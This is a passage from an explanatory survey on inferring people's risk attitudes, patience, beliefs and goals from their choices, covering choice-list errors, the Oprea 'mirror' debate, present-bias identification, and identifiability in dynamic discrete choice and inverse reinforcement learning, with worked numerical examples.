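Splitting the money is worth 8% more in the first two rows and 50% more in the third. If ρ equaled a, the percentage would be the same in every row. The prediction fits the part of Andreoni and Sprenger's effect that Cheung traced to diversification, but not the half that remained when a single roll decided both payments. Miao and Zhong (2015), in another comment titled *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, had people divide money between earlier and later payments under a wider range of risks. They concluded that the choices support separating attitude to risk from intertemporal substitution, but not a special preference for certainty.

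An observer who accepts this model needs two kinds of choices to identify its three numbers. Choices between gambles identify a if people play the gambles and spend the winnings immediately. Choices about how to divide secure payments between two dates identify d and ρ, provided that the interest rate varies and people spend the money when it arrives. If the later payment has a chance h of failing, its certainty equivalent is multiplied by (1 − h)^(1/a), so the weight on the later date becomes d × (1 − h)^(ρ/a). The choices then identify only that product, and to find d the observer must also vary how reliable the payer is or find out how reliable the person thinks the payer is.

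Researchers can also test the model by asking people when they would like to learn the result of a future gamble. If a is below ρ, a person should want to learn it early, even if they can't act on it. If a is above ρ, they should prefer to learn it late, and if the two are equal, they should not care. Epper and Fehr-Duda report that in experiments with money, a substantial share of people prefer to find out late. If someone's choices between gambles and between dates imply that a is below ρ, but they still prefer to find out late, then at least one of the estimates is wrong or the model does not describe them.

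## Can random error or confusion pass for caution?

The calculations so far treat every choice as one the person meant to make. But people misread questions, lose interest and guess. These mistakes often don't average out, even over many people.

Researchers commonly measure caution with a choice list, a table in which every row offers the same gamble against a different sure amount. Suppose the gamble is a coin toss for $100, and ten rows offer sure amounts of $12, $17, $22, and so on up to $57. A risk-neutral person values the toss at $50, so they should take it in the first eight rows and take the sure amount in the last two. Now suppose they pick the wrong option in 20% of rows, at random. On average, they wrongly take the sure amount in 1.6 of the first eight rows and wrongly take the gamble in 0.4 of the last two, so they take the sure amount 3.2 times instead of 2. An observer who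 counts these choices will estimate that they value the toss at about $44 and conclude that they are cautious.

In general, someone who should make s safe choices in n rows, and who errs at a rate e, makes an average of

s + e × (n − 2s)

safe choices. Errors therefore pull everyone toward the middle of the list. If the sure amounts ran from $42 to $87, the same person should make eight safe choices but would average 6.8, and would seem to enjoy risk.

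The bias matters most when an observer compares groups that make mistakes at different rates. With a 5% error rate, a risk-neutral group would average 2.3 safe choices on the first list and 7.7 on the second. A second group, also risk-neutral but with a 20% error rate, would look more cautious than the first group on the first list and less cautious on the second.

Several experiments had found that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk-averse. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) tested whether errors could explain this, using a large sample of the Danish population. They changed the choice lists so that random choices would bias the results in different directions, and produced both negative and positive correlations between risk aversion and cognitive ability. They concluded that cognitive ability is related to how randomly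 people choose, not to their attitude to risk. In an earlier version, they also estimated a model that let some people choose more randomly than others, and found no significant relation between risk aversion and cognitive ability.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

A balanced list, with equal numbers of rows above and below $50, would remove the bias for risk-neutral people, but it would make cautious people look less cautious than they are. So researchers usually account for people's mistakes in their models. The most common approach is the logit model, which adds a random error to the utility of each option and assumes the person picks the option with the higher total. This gives the same choice probabilities as Boltzmann rationality.

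*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that this can make a more cautious person look more willing to gamble. In its example, a person chooses between $5 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. The value of x dollars is x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or log x when γ is 1, where γ is relative risk aversion. Anyone with γ above about 0.19 prefers the $5. The table shows how often the logit model predicts that people will take the gamble anyway, and what happens if the errors affect γ instead.

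| Risk aversion (γ) | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Takes the gamble, errors in utility | Takes the gamble, errors in γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% | 36% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 23% | 31% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 44% | 1% |

In the third column, the chance of gambling falls until γ reaches about 0.75 and then rises again. It rises because more curvature compresses the utility scale while the errors stay the same size. The gap in utility between $1 and $5 is 4 when γ is 0, 1.6 when γ is 1, and only 0.25 when γ is 5. At γ = 5 the errors are so large relative to the gap that the model predicts someone who values the gamble at $1.03 will choose it over $5 almost half the time.

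An observer using this model can't always work backward from choices to risk aversion. Someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could have a γ of about 0.32 or 2. The model also limits how much risk aversion an observer can infer, even from someone who almost never gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier, with either of the two standard utility functions, and that larger prizes make it worse. In principle, the same flaw affects estimates of impatience, but with the payments experimenters typically offer, it appears only at implausibly high discount rates.

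Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is a random parameter model, in which a person's risk aversion, γ, varies from one choice to the next. The person takes the gamble only when γ is below 0.19, which becomes less likely as their average γ rises. When they applied both models to the Danish data of Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated average risk aversion at 0.66 with errors in utility and 0.75 with random variation in γ. For the most cautious people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

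*Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2024) lets curvature and the discount rate vary together. It reanalyzes choices by 202 of the Danish subjects and finds an average γ of 0.78 and an average discount rate of 12.5%. Models with errors in utility gave similar group averages but implausible estimates for many individuals, including extreme risk-seeking and huge or negative discount rates. These were mostly people who had chosen the same way throughout at least one list, and there were about a hundred of them.

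One of these models also misclassified caution as impatience. Its estimates of γ could not go much above 1, although a third of the subjects seemed to have a higher γ, so it compensated by overestimating impatience.

Apesteguia and colleagues also reanalyzed Andreoni and Sprenger's convex time budgets. The model with errors in utility could fit the many all-or-nothing allocations only if each extra dollar was worth more than the last. The random parameter model fit both those allocations and the even splits with slightly concave utility. Its estimated discount rate, about 34% a year, was little more than half the other model's.

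However, the random parameter model treats every inconsistency as a real change in what the person wants. It assigns zero probability to choosing an option that is worse in every respect, so Apesteguia and colleagues left out the questions that included one. They note that a small chance of pure mistakes would be easy to add.

### Gambles without the risk

If gambles are hard to value, many people may misjudge them in the same direction rather than at random, and more data would only make this shared error look more like a preference. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested for such errors by removing the risk from gambles while leaving them just as hard to value.

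Each question showed a set of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the person would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average amount in the 100 boxes, which in this example is a certain $22.50. The mirror carries no risk, so a person's attitude to risk can't affect what it is worth, and anyone who values this one at $18 is making a mistake.

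The 184 people in the main experiment valued lotteries in the way that probability weighting predicts, for both gains and losses. They made the same errors with mirrors, where the pattern was about 97% as strong. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. Only 14% of people showed these patterns with lotteries but not with mirrors. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from average payoffs with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62), which Oprea takes as evidence that the same mental shortcuts produce both.

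The results were weaker among 113 students who had more training and five times the stakes. The weighting pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment also titled *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity*, argue that the experiment confused people. Three quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. The rest mostly valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as probability weighting predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn adds that 21% of subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

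Simonsohn also points out that careless answers drift toward the middle of the scale, as they do on a choice list. Suppose someone values every dollar equally, but a fifth of their answers are random sums between $0 and $25. On average, they will value a 10% chance of $25 at 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50. That looks like a weight of 18%, close to the 19% in Tversky and Kahneman's formula. They will value a 90% chance at $20.50, which looks like a weight of 82%. Guessing would produce the same answers for mirrors. People who guess a lot would show a strong pattern in both lotteries and mirrors, so guessing could also explain the correlation between the two.

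In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) says the questions were there to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along. Among people who made no errors, the median value of a mirror was about right, but the mean still showed the pattern, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. About three quarters of all errors went in the direction prospect theory predicts. But random answers would also lean that way, because a scale from $0 to $25 has far more room above $2.50 than below it.

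Choices between two options avoid this problem, since guessing only moves the share choosing each option toward 50%. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, while Simonsohn cites one by George Wu in which people treated the two very differently.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports larger tests with more than 4,000 people. In a typical question, people chose between a 50% chance of $30 and a sure $14 or $16, with each sure amount equally likely to be offered. A risk-neutral person would take the sure amount half the time, as would someone guessing, so random error could not look like caution. In the riskless version, both options paid a fixed amount, but people had to calculate one of them. The table shows how often they chose the amount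 that needed no calculation.

| Version of the experiment | Real risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|
| People described the options after all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| People described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Tasks modeled on Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Same tasks, with a reminder when there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Same tasks, only people with no quiz errors | 81% | 49% |

Once people understood the task, their caution about real gambles hardly changed, but the apparent caution in riskless tasks almost disappeared. When people described the options before choosing, they mistook a riskless task for a gamble 12% of the time. In those cases they chose the plainly stated amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% otherwise. Bernheim and colleagues also found that errors on the practice questions predicted later misunderstandings, even though people had seen the right answers.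 People who made no such errors were slightly more cautious about real gambles, whereas they should have been less cautious there too if the errors were only a sign of inattention and shortcuts.

These experiments tested general caution and the common ratio effect, in which people take more risk when both options become less likely to pay. They did not repeat the valuations of small and large chances that Oprea's main result is based on.

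### Mistakes about delay

Random answers can also distort measured patience. Suppose someone with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.9 values $100 in one year at $90 and $100 in ten years at about $35. If a fifth of their answers are random sums between $0 and $100, the averages will be $82 and $38. The true interest rate is 11% a year for both delays, but an observer would infer 22% from the short one and 10% from the long one, so the person would seem to follow hyperbolic discounting.

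Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, looked for mistakes of this kind by giving people tasks that required similar calculations but paid all the money immediately. The hyperbolic pattern was nearly the same as with real delays. It was stronger in people who contradicted themselves or were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the questions more complicated. In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and colleagues conclude that such mistakes would make people choose hyperbolically even if their true discounting were exponential.

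The finding concerns how discount rates change with the length of the delay, so it does not mean that all impatience is a mistake. But mistakes may affect the overall level of discount rates too. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber report that people's uncertainty about their own answers helps explain why they often appear very impatient. People who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

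Bernheim and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with this evidence. When they asked people why they were not fully confident in a choice between gambles, the most common main reason was that the option they chose was risky. Only 22% of choices had a main reason implying that the person thought they could have chosen better. People may have similar reasons for doubt about delayed payments, and some may have mistaken the immediate payments for delayed ones.

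### How much measured caution is difficulty?

Comparing the two columns in Bernheim and colleagues' table gives a rough estimate of how much apparent caution comes from something other than risk. When people described the options only afterward, they chose the sure amount 26 percentage points more often than a risk-neutral person would, and 14 of those points, or 54%, also appeared without risk. With Oprea's kind of task and a reminder, 3 of 26 points, or 12%, also appeared without risk. The lower share is more credible for simple choices like these, because people who mistake a riskless task for a gamble inflate the higher one. It could still be too low if risk itself makes options harder to value.

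Estimates of how much of the overvaluing of small chances comes from mistakes range from nearly all, in Oprea's averages, to almost none, in the median answers of people who passed the quiz. Mistakes could also account for much of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about delay, but the evidence doesn't show how much of impatience as a whole they explain.

Researchers could narrow these ranges by repeating Oprea's valuations with people who have just stated correctly what each option pays, and by using scales on which guessing would push answers away from the expected pattern. If the scale for a 10% chance of $25 ran only from $0 to $4, random guesses would average $2, below the correct $2.50. People who still valued the lottery above $2.50, but not its mirror, would be giving the small chance extra weight. Oprea suggests the converse experiment, which would keep the risk but make the gambles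 easier to value, but notes that it is hard to know in advance what would make them easy.

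## What does a long record of decisions reveal about goals, beliefs and patience?

Outside experiments, people make long series of decisions, each of which affects the situation they face next, as when someone maintains a vehicle, builds a career or saves for retirement. A long enough record shows how often the person makes each choice in each situation, but each choice still depends on rewards, beliefs and patience together.

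Economists study long records of decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, and computer scientists study them with inverse reinforcement learning. To explain inconsistent behavior, economists usually assume that the person always takes the better option but has passing reasons that the observer can't see. A popular version of inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the person gets some reward simply for varying their choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the standard forms of the two models predict the same behavior, which follows the Boltzmann rule, so no record of decisions could show which explanation is correct.

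Suppose a driver decides each year whether to have their van serviced. The van is either sound or worn, and if the driver skips the service it will be worn next year. Let c be the cost of a service to the driver, g the extra reward from a year with a sound van, q the chance they think a service has of leaving the van sound next year, and d their discount factor. With a suitable scale for the rewards, the Boltzmann rule gives

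log(chance of servicing / chance of skipping) = d × q × g − c

The equation includes only next year's gain, because the van's condition in later years depends on later decisions. The four drivers below all satisfy it.

| Driver | Gain from a sound van (g) | Cost of a service (c) | Believed chance that a service works (q) | Discount factor (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.9 |
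| Doubtful | 4 | 1 | 50% | 0.9 |
| Impatient | 3.6 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Hobbyist | 0 | −0.8 | 100% | 0.9 |

The right side of the equation is 0.8 for all of them, so each has the van serviced in 69% of years, whatever its condition. The hobbyist doesn't care about the state of the van but enjoys the servicing. (As usual in these models, any caution about money is already part of g.)

### Nine unknowns and two observations

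The van has two states and the driver has two actions, so a general model has four rewards, one for each action in each state. It also has four beliefs about the chance that the van will be sound next year, one for each action in each state, and one discount factor. That makes nine unknowns, but even an endless record of choices provides only two numbers, how often the driver services the van when it is sound and how often when it is worn.

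In larger problems, the unknowns outnumber the data by even more. With 100 states and two actions, an observer has to infer 200 rewards, 19,800 beliefs and a discount factor from only 100 observed frequencies. Rawat and Rust explain that behavior can't identify a single set of these values without further restrictions.

John Rust proved an early version of this result in 1994. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, describe these models as "generically not identified" and work out exactly how much more must be known to identify them. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) note that until recently most proofs of identification dealt with this by taking everything except the rewards as known.

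The record does show how the van's condition changed after each decision, so the observer can estimate the chance of each change. If the observer assumes that the driver knows these chances too, the four beliefs are no longer unknown. An observer who also picks a discount factor still has to find four rewards from two frequencies. The usual solution is to fix the reward for one action in every state, for example by setting the reward for skipping to zero. That leaves two unknown rewards, and exactly one pair of values fits the two frequencies.

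In the van example, however, this answer describes the hobbyist. If skipping the service is worth zero whether the van is sound or worn, a sound van has no advantage, so the driver must be servicing it for fun. The model fits the careful driver's behavior perfectly but gets their goal wrong. It fits equally well with any discount factor, because someone who enjoys the service now doesn't need to think about next year. Rawat and Rust call the assumption that skipping is worth zero "far from innocuous."

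Assuming a fixed reward for one action is more believable when that action ends the series of decisions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, so it is reasonable to set the reward for quitting to zero.

### How different rewards produce the same behavior

A general formula connects the careful driver to the hobbyist. Take any reward function r(s, a), where s is the state and a the action, and choose any number h(s) for each state. Then define new rewards

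r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + d × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action might lead. The new rewards pay the person in advance for reaching a state, and take the payment back when they leave it. Over a whole path from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

−h(s₀) + d × h(s₁) − d × h(s₁) + d² × h(s₂) − d² × h(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −h(s₀). This term depends on where the person starts, not on what they do, so it changes the value of every plan by the same amount and doesn't affect which one they choose. Computer scientists call the transformation potential-based reward shaping, a term from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell.

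Setting h to 2 for a sound van and 0 for a worn one turns the careful driver's rewards into the hobbyist's.

| State and action | Careful driver's reward | d × E[h(s′)] | h(s) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, service | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sound, skip | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Worn, service | −1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Worn, skip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The transformation moves value from the result of an action to the action itself, so the observer can't tell whether the driver wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that under the Boltzmann rule, if the observer knows the driver's beliefs and discount factor, the rewards this transformation produces are the only other ones that fit. One free number for each state therefore remains undetermined, however long the record is.

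The ambiguity doesn't affect some predictions. If a subsidy makes each service cheaper by 0.5, the log odds of servicing rise to 1.3 for both drivers, and each will have the van serviced 79% of the time. But if both get a new van whose condition doesn't depend on servicing, the careful driver has only the cost of 1 to consider and services it 27% of the time, while the hobbyist still services it 69% of the time.

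The two reward functions are no longer equivalent because the 1.8 in the table is an average over the outcomes each action used to have. With the new van, servicing no longer makes a sound van more likely, but the hobbyist's reward still includes the 1.8. If the formula had added the bonus only when the van actually ended up sound, the terms would have canceled in the new situation too.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained algorithms to imitate a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. One algorithm had learned a reward that mixed the goal with the way the original body moved, and it failed completely. Another had learned the reward and the h terms separately, and it found a new way to crawl. But this separation is guaranteed only if each action's result is certain and rewards depend on the state alone. The careful driver's rewards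 don't meet the second condition, because servicing has a cost.

### Learning the discount factor

To estimate the discount factor rather than assume it, researchers need something that changes an action's future results but not its immediate reward. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction. Experiments on patience use the same idea by varying a later payment and keeping the present one fixed.

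Suppose a service costs the driver the same in two situations, but in the second it also brings a benefit worth 1 next year and a cost worth 1 the year after. The log odds of servicing should then differ between the situations by d − d², where d is the discount factor. If the observer finds a difference of 0.24, the discount factor could be 0.4 or 0.6. Both fit because a less patient driver gives less weight to the benefit but also to the cost that follows it. If the difference were more than 0.25, no discount factor would fit, and the observer would know that one of the assumptions was wrong.

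Abbring and Daljord (2020) show that, in general, an exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values when beliefs are correct. Contrary to common intuition, that set may contain more than one value. The restriction also makes the model testable, because without it the model could fit any choices.

The assumption of correct beliefs is often doubtful. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, cite a study that compared people's beliefs about their own lifespans with official statistics. Errors in these beliefs led young people to save 30% too little and retired people to draw down their savings 15% more slowly. An observer who assumed that both groups knew their odds of survival would probably underestimate the patience of the young and overestimate that of the retired.

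Present bias adds another unknown. The usual model gives every future reward an extra weight b on top of the ordinary discount factor d, so rewards one, two and three periods away have weights of b × d, b × d² and b × d³. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) shows that two exclusion restrictions narrow b and d to a finite number of pairs. The proof assumes that people correctly foresee their own present bias. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang used an earlier method in 2015 to study decisions about mammograms, but the proof behind it turned out to be wrong.

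Even when the theory allows only one pair of values for b and d, the data may barely distinguish it from others. Someone with b = 0.8 and d = 0.9 gives a reward in the next period a weight of 0.72, as does someone with b = 0.75 and d = 0.96. Their weights differ only for later rewards, and two periods away they are still close, at 0.65 and 0.69. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues found that they could estimate the product b × d precisely but neither part well. They suggest looking instead for preference reversals, or for people who choose to limit their own future options.

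### Why deadlines don't reveal present bias

A person who leaves a task until the last moment may be present-biased, or may be patient and hoping for an easier day. Suppose two people each have two days to pay a parking fine, and missing the deadline brings a later penalty worth 10. The effort of paying varies from day to day. One person has no present bias, and the other has b = 0.5 and knows it. Neither discounts the future otherwise.

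| | No present bias | Present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on an easy day (25% of days) | 2 | 1 |
| Effort on a middling day (25% of days) | 8 | 4 |
| Effort on a hard day (50% of days) | 12 | 6 |
| Weight of the penalty on the last day | 10 | 5 |
| Expected cost of waiting, on the first day | 7.5 | 3.1 |

On the second and last day, both people pay unless the day is hard, because the effort is worse than the penalty only on a hard day. On the first day, both pay only if the day is easy. Their records therefore look the same to an observer, with a 25% chance of paying on the first day and, if they haven't paid by then, a 50% chance on the second.

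*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, by Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack, studies records in which the chance of finishing a task never falls as the deadline approaches. It proves that for any such record, any discount factor and any degree of present bias, some distribution of costs and benefits reproduces the record exactly. This holds both for people who fully foresee their bias and for people who are completely unaware of it.

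Researchers can get an estimate by assuming a shape for the distribution, but the assumed shape then determines the estimate. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person has no present bias, so b is 1. The researcher has unlimited data and knows the discount factor and the mean and variance of the payoffs, but guesses the wrong shape. The estimate of b is about 0.82 with a normal distribution, 0.76 with the logistic distribution that standard choice models imply, and 0.56 with an extreme value distribution. Several of the wrong models fit almost perfectly, so the researcher would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

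Adding more deadlines may not help much in identifying present bias. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, consider a task with deadlines after 20, 40 and 60 days and a further penalty for missing each one. People finish more often before each deadline and less often just after it, whether or not they are present-biased. In the paper's numerical examples, a present-biased person with b = 0.8 behaves almost exactly like an unbiased person whose effort costs vary over a wider range. Their records are not identical, but Heffetz and colleagues doubt that real data could distinguish them.

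It helps to know what the person would pay in each period to keep the option of finishing later. As the deadline approaches, that amount falls quickly if the person is waiting for an easier day, because the chance of getting one shrinks, and more slowly if the person is merely impatient. But in Heidhues and Strack's example, five periods of such data gave almost no information about b. Twenty periods gave a tight estimate, but only if the researcher already knew the discount factor.

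### Recovering beliefs

An observer who knows the rewards can instead infer beliefs. If the observer knows that g is 4, c is 1 and d is 0.9, then 0.8 = 0.9 × q × 4 − 1, so the driver must think a service has a 50% chance of working.

Sports provide unusually clear goals. In a 2025 study described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about how serve direction affects their chance of winning a game. They assumed that winning is worth 1 to the server and losing is worth 0, and they restricted the form that beliefs could take. Unlike most decisions outside sports, this setting also rules out risk attitudes and time preferences almost completely as explanations. Utility curvature cancels out, as in bets with a single prize, and a game is too short for impatience to matter.

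An and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes recover beliefs and rewards together, provided the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the hidden influences on each choice. If the decisions will end at a known date, the person's choices change as that date approaches. If the person's beliefs stay fixed, the same beliefs must explain the choices in every period, and with enough periods only one set of beliefs can do so.

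Suppose all four drivers in the van example will scrap their vans at the end of the final year. A service in that year brings no later benefit, so the careful, doubtful and impatient drivers will service the van only 27% of the time, while the hobbyist will still do so 69% of the time. The observer can therefore use the final year to tell who was servicing the van for its later benefits. But in the earlier years the careful and doubtful drivers still behave alike, because their choices depend only on q × g, which is 2 for both. To separate them, the observer needs a problem in which choices vary more from year to year.

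When decisions have no end date, the method of An and colleagues requires another variable that affects rewards linearly and changes according to known probabilities. They applied the method to American survey data on whether married women work, and inferred the women's expectations about household income. Women in low-income households overestimated the chance that income would rise, and those in high-income households overestimated the chance that it would fall. In a simulation with correct beliefs, women with low and medium incomes worked more and women with high incomes worked less.

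Nobody asked the women about their beliefs, so these estimates are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. If the discount factor is wrong, for example, the inferred beliefs may be skewed to compensate. The method also assumes that people never learn from experience, which is hard to accept over a long record.

### Watching someone in two environments

An observer can also resolve the ambiguity about rewards by watching someone in a second environment. When the careful driver gets the new van that doesn't benefit from servicing, the log odds of servicing are −1, so c must be 1. The log odds were 0.8 with the old van, so if the observer knows that q is 100% and d is 0.9, g must be 2.

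The observer can also work out the rewards from two people who share them but have different discount factors. Suppose a second driver has the careful driver's rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. This driver's log odds of having the van serviced are 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so they have it serviced half the time. The observer has two equations, 0.9 × g − c = 0.8 and 0.5 × g − c = 0, and again finds that g is 2 and c is 1.

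Cao and colleagues prove more generally that behavior in two environments or under two discount factors identifies the rewards up to a constant, if the two differ enough in how they affect the value of future states. Adding the same constant to every reward never changes behavior. They also show that a known end date can identify the rewards to the same degree if the person's actions have varied enough effects.

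In practice the differences need to be large. If the two drivers' discount factors were 0.9 and 0.88, their log odds would be 0.8 and 0.76. An error of less than half a percentage point in how often one of them services the van could then change the estimate of g from 2 to 1 or 3.

The result also takes beliefs and discount factors as given, so it can separate one kind of reward from another but can't separate rewards from beliefs or patience. If the careful driver doesn't believe that the new van maintains itself, they will keep servicing it 69% of the time, and an observer who assumes they know it does will mistake them for a hobbyist. An observer who uses two people's decisions to identify rewards must already know how patient each person is and be right that they want the same things.

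### When plans change with time

A person's rewards are harder to interpret if their discounting makes them change their plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits of exercise, which come one step later, have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t).

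| Plan | Value before joining | Value after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | – |
| Join, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Join, exercise and benefit | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

Before joining, the best plan is to join and exercise, but after joining, going home looks better. Skalse and Abate define three types of people by how they handle this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person doesn't realize they will change their mind, so they join and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. All three have the same rewards and discount function.

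The sophisticated person's choices are especially hard to interpret. Suppose a second sophisticated person gets a reward of only −2 from exercising and only 2 from its benefits. After joining, exercise would be worth −2 + 2/2 = −1 to them, the same as for the first person, so they won't join either. Skalse and Abate's version of the Boltzmann rule predicts the same frequencies for both people at every step, even allowing for occasional lapses. But an adviser who weighted every date equally should recommend the gym to the first person, whose rewards add up to 13, and not to the second, whose rewards add up to −1.

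Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost every environment where decisions end after a limited number of steps, provided the observed person and the planner use discount functions that give the next step different weights relative to the present. For every reward function in such an environment, another one produces the same behavior in the observed person but a different policy for the planner. This applies to all three types, and no amount of data from that environment removes the ambiguity.

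The theorem also covers ordinary exponential discounting. The careful driver and the hobbyist behave alike when the discount factor d is 0.9, but at 0.5 the careful driver would service the van 50% of the time and the hobbyist 69%. A machine that inferred the hobbyist's rewards from a careful driver's behavior could therefore predict that driver's habits perfectly, yet plan badly for them if it used any other discount factor.

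The theorem doesn't establish that the twin is plausible, and an observer may have good reason to rule out a driver who services vans for fun. The theorem also covers only what one environment can reveal. If people could commit to exercising when they joined the gym, the first sophisticated person would accept, because the whole plan is worth 1 to them in advance. The second would refuse, because the plan is worth −1 − 2/2 + 2/3, or about −1.3, to them.

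## Can a machine learn a person's goals and attitude to risk together?

In the van example, the rewards already included any caution the driver had about money. Such rewards are enough to describe what the driver does, but they mix what the driver wants with how they feel about taking chances to get it. To separate the two, a machine needs one function for the goal and another for the attitude to risk.

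### When the machine already knows the goal

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, start with the easier problem. The machine knows the reward for every step and has to infer only how the person feels about risk. The person adds up the rewards from a whole series of H decisions and chooses the plan that maximizes

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

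where U is a function that rises with the total. As before, a straight line makes the person risk-neutral and a concave curve makes them cautious.

Because U applies to the total, past winnings can affect the next choice. Suppose a person can take €50 or a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the €50 if they have won nothing so far, but to consider the gamble if they already have €1,000. If the gamble has a 40% chance of paying €150 and U is the square root function, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed €24 to someone with no winnings and a guaranteed €59 to someone with €1,000, so only the second person should gamble.

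Most methods assume that choices depend only on the current situation. If a record contained equal numbers of both cases, such a method would find a person who takes the €50 half the time, and would conclude that they don't care which option they get. Adding past winnings to the description of each situation would fix this, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli keep it manageable by rounding the rewards. (Past winnings make no difference to someone with exponential utility.)

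Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would play a game with five moves and four levels. On each move, a player could collect the payment for their level, collect double with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The players said what they would do in 33 combinations of level, move number and winnings, and 10 of the 15 chose differently depending on their winnings.

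The players knew all the payments and odds, so mistaken beliefs are an unlikely explanation. But the choices were hypothetical, and a careless player whose answers varied at random would also have counted among the ten. The study is therefore better evidence against models that ignore past winnings than for this model.

### What one environment leaves open

If nothing depends on chance, the machine can't learn anything about U. Each plan then has a fixed total reward, and any increasing U ranks those totals in the same order. A cautious person and a risk-neutral person with the same rewards would take the same route through a maze, and watching them solve more mazes wouldn't help the machine tell them apart.

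Even when outcomes depend on chance, one environment may reveal little. Suppose again that the value of x euros is x^a. If someone with no winnings prefers €50 to a 40% chance of €150, the machine learns only that a is below about 0.83, so it could be 0.8 or 0.2. If the chance rose to 60%, a person with a = 0.8 would gamble, while a person with a = 0.2 would still take the €50.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit a person's behavior perfectly in one environment and have no best plan in common once the odds or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a plan that is almost ideal under one function may be much worse under the other. So if a machine imitates the person imperfectly, their behavior isn't enough to determine how much its errors matter to them. When Lazzati and Metelli fitted a utility function to one player's answers, the result depended partly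 on the function their algorithm started from.

Only one function U fits if the machine sees the person's best plans in every possible environment with at least three states, two actions and two steps. The example suggests why. Suppose the machine raises the chance of winning €150 until the person prefers the gamble to a certain €50. If they switch at 58%, U(50) must be 58% of U(150), taking U(0) as zero. Repeating this with other sums would trace out the whole curve.

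No machine will observe a person in every environment, but a few well-chosen ones might be enough in practice. The more serious limitation is that the person must know the odds in all of them. Otherwise, the machine could mistake pessimism about the odds for caution.

### Learning the goal as well

Lazzati and Metelli leave the problem of learning the rewards and U together to future work. A small example shows the difficulty. One person gets a reward of 4 from a concert and 1 from a film, and their U is the square root. Another gets 2 from a concert and 1 from a film, and their U is a straight line. For both, a concert has twice the utility of a film, so a film is exactly as good as a 50% chance of a concert. They will agree about every gamble with a single outing as its prize.

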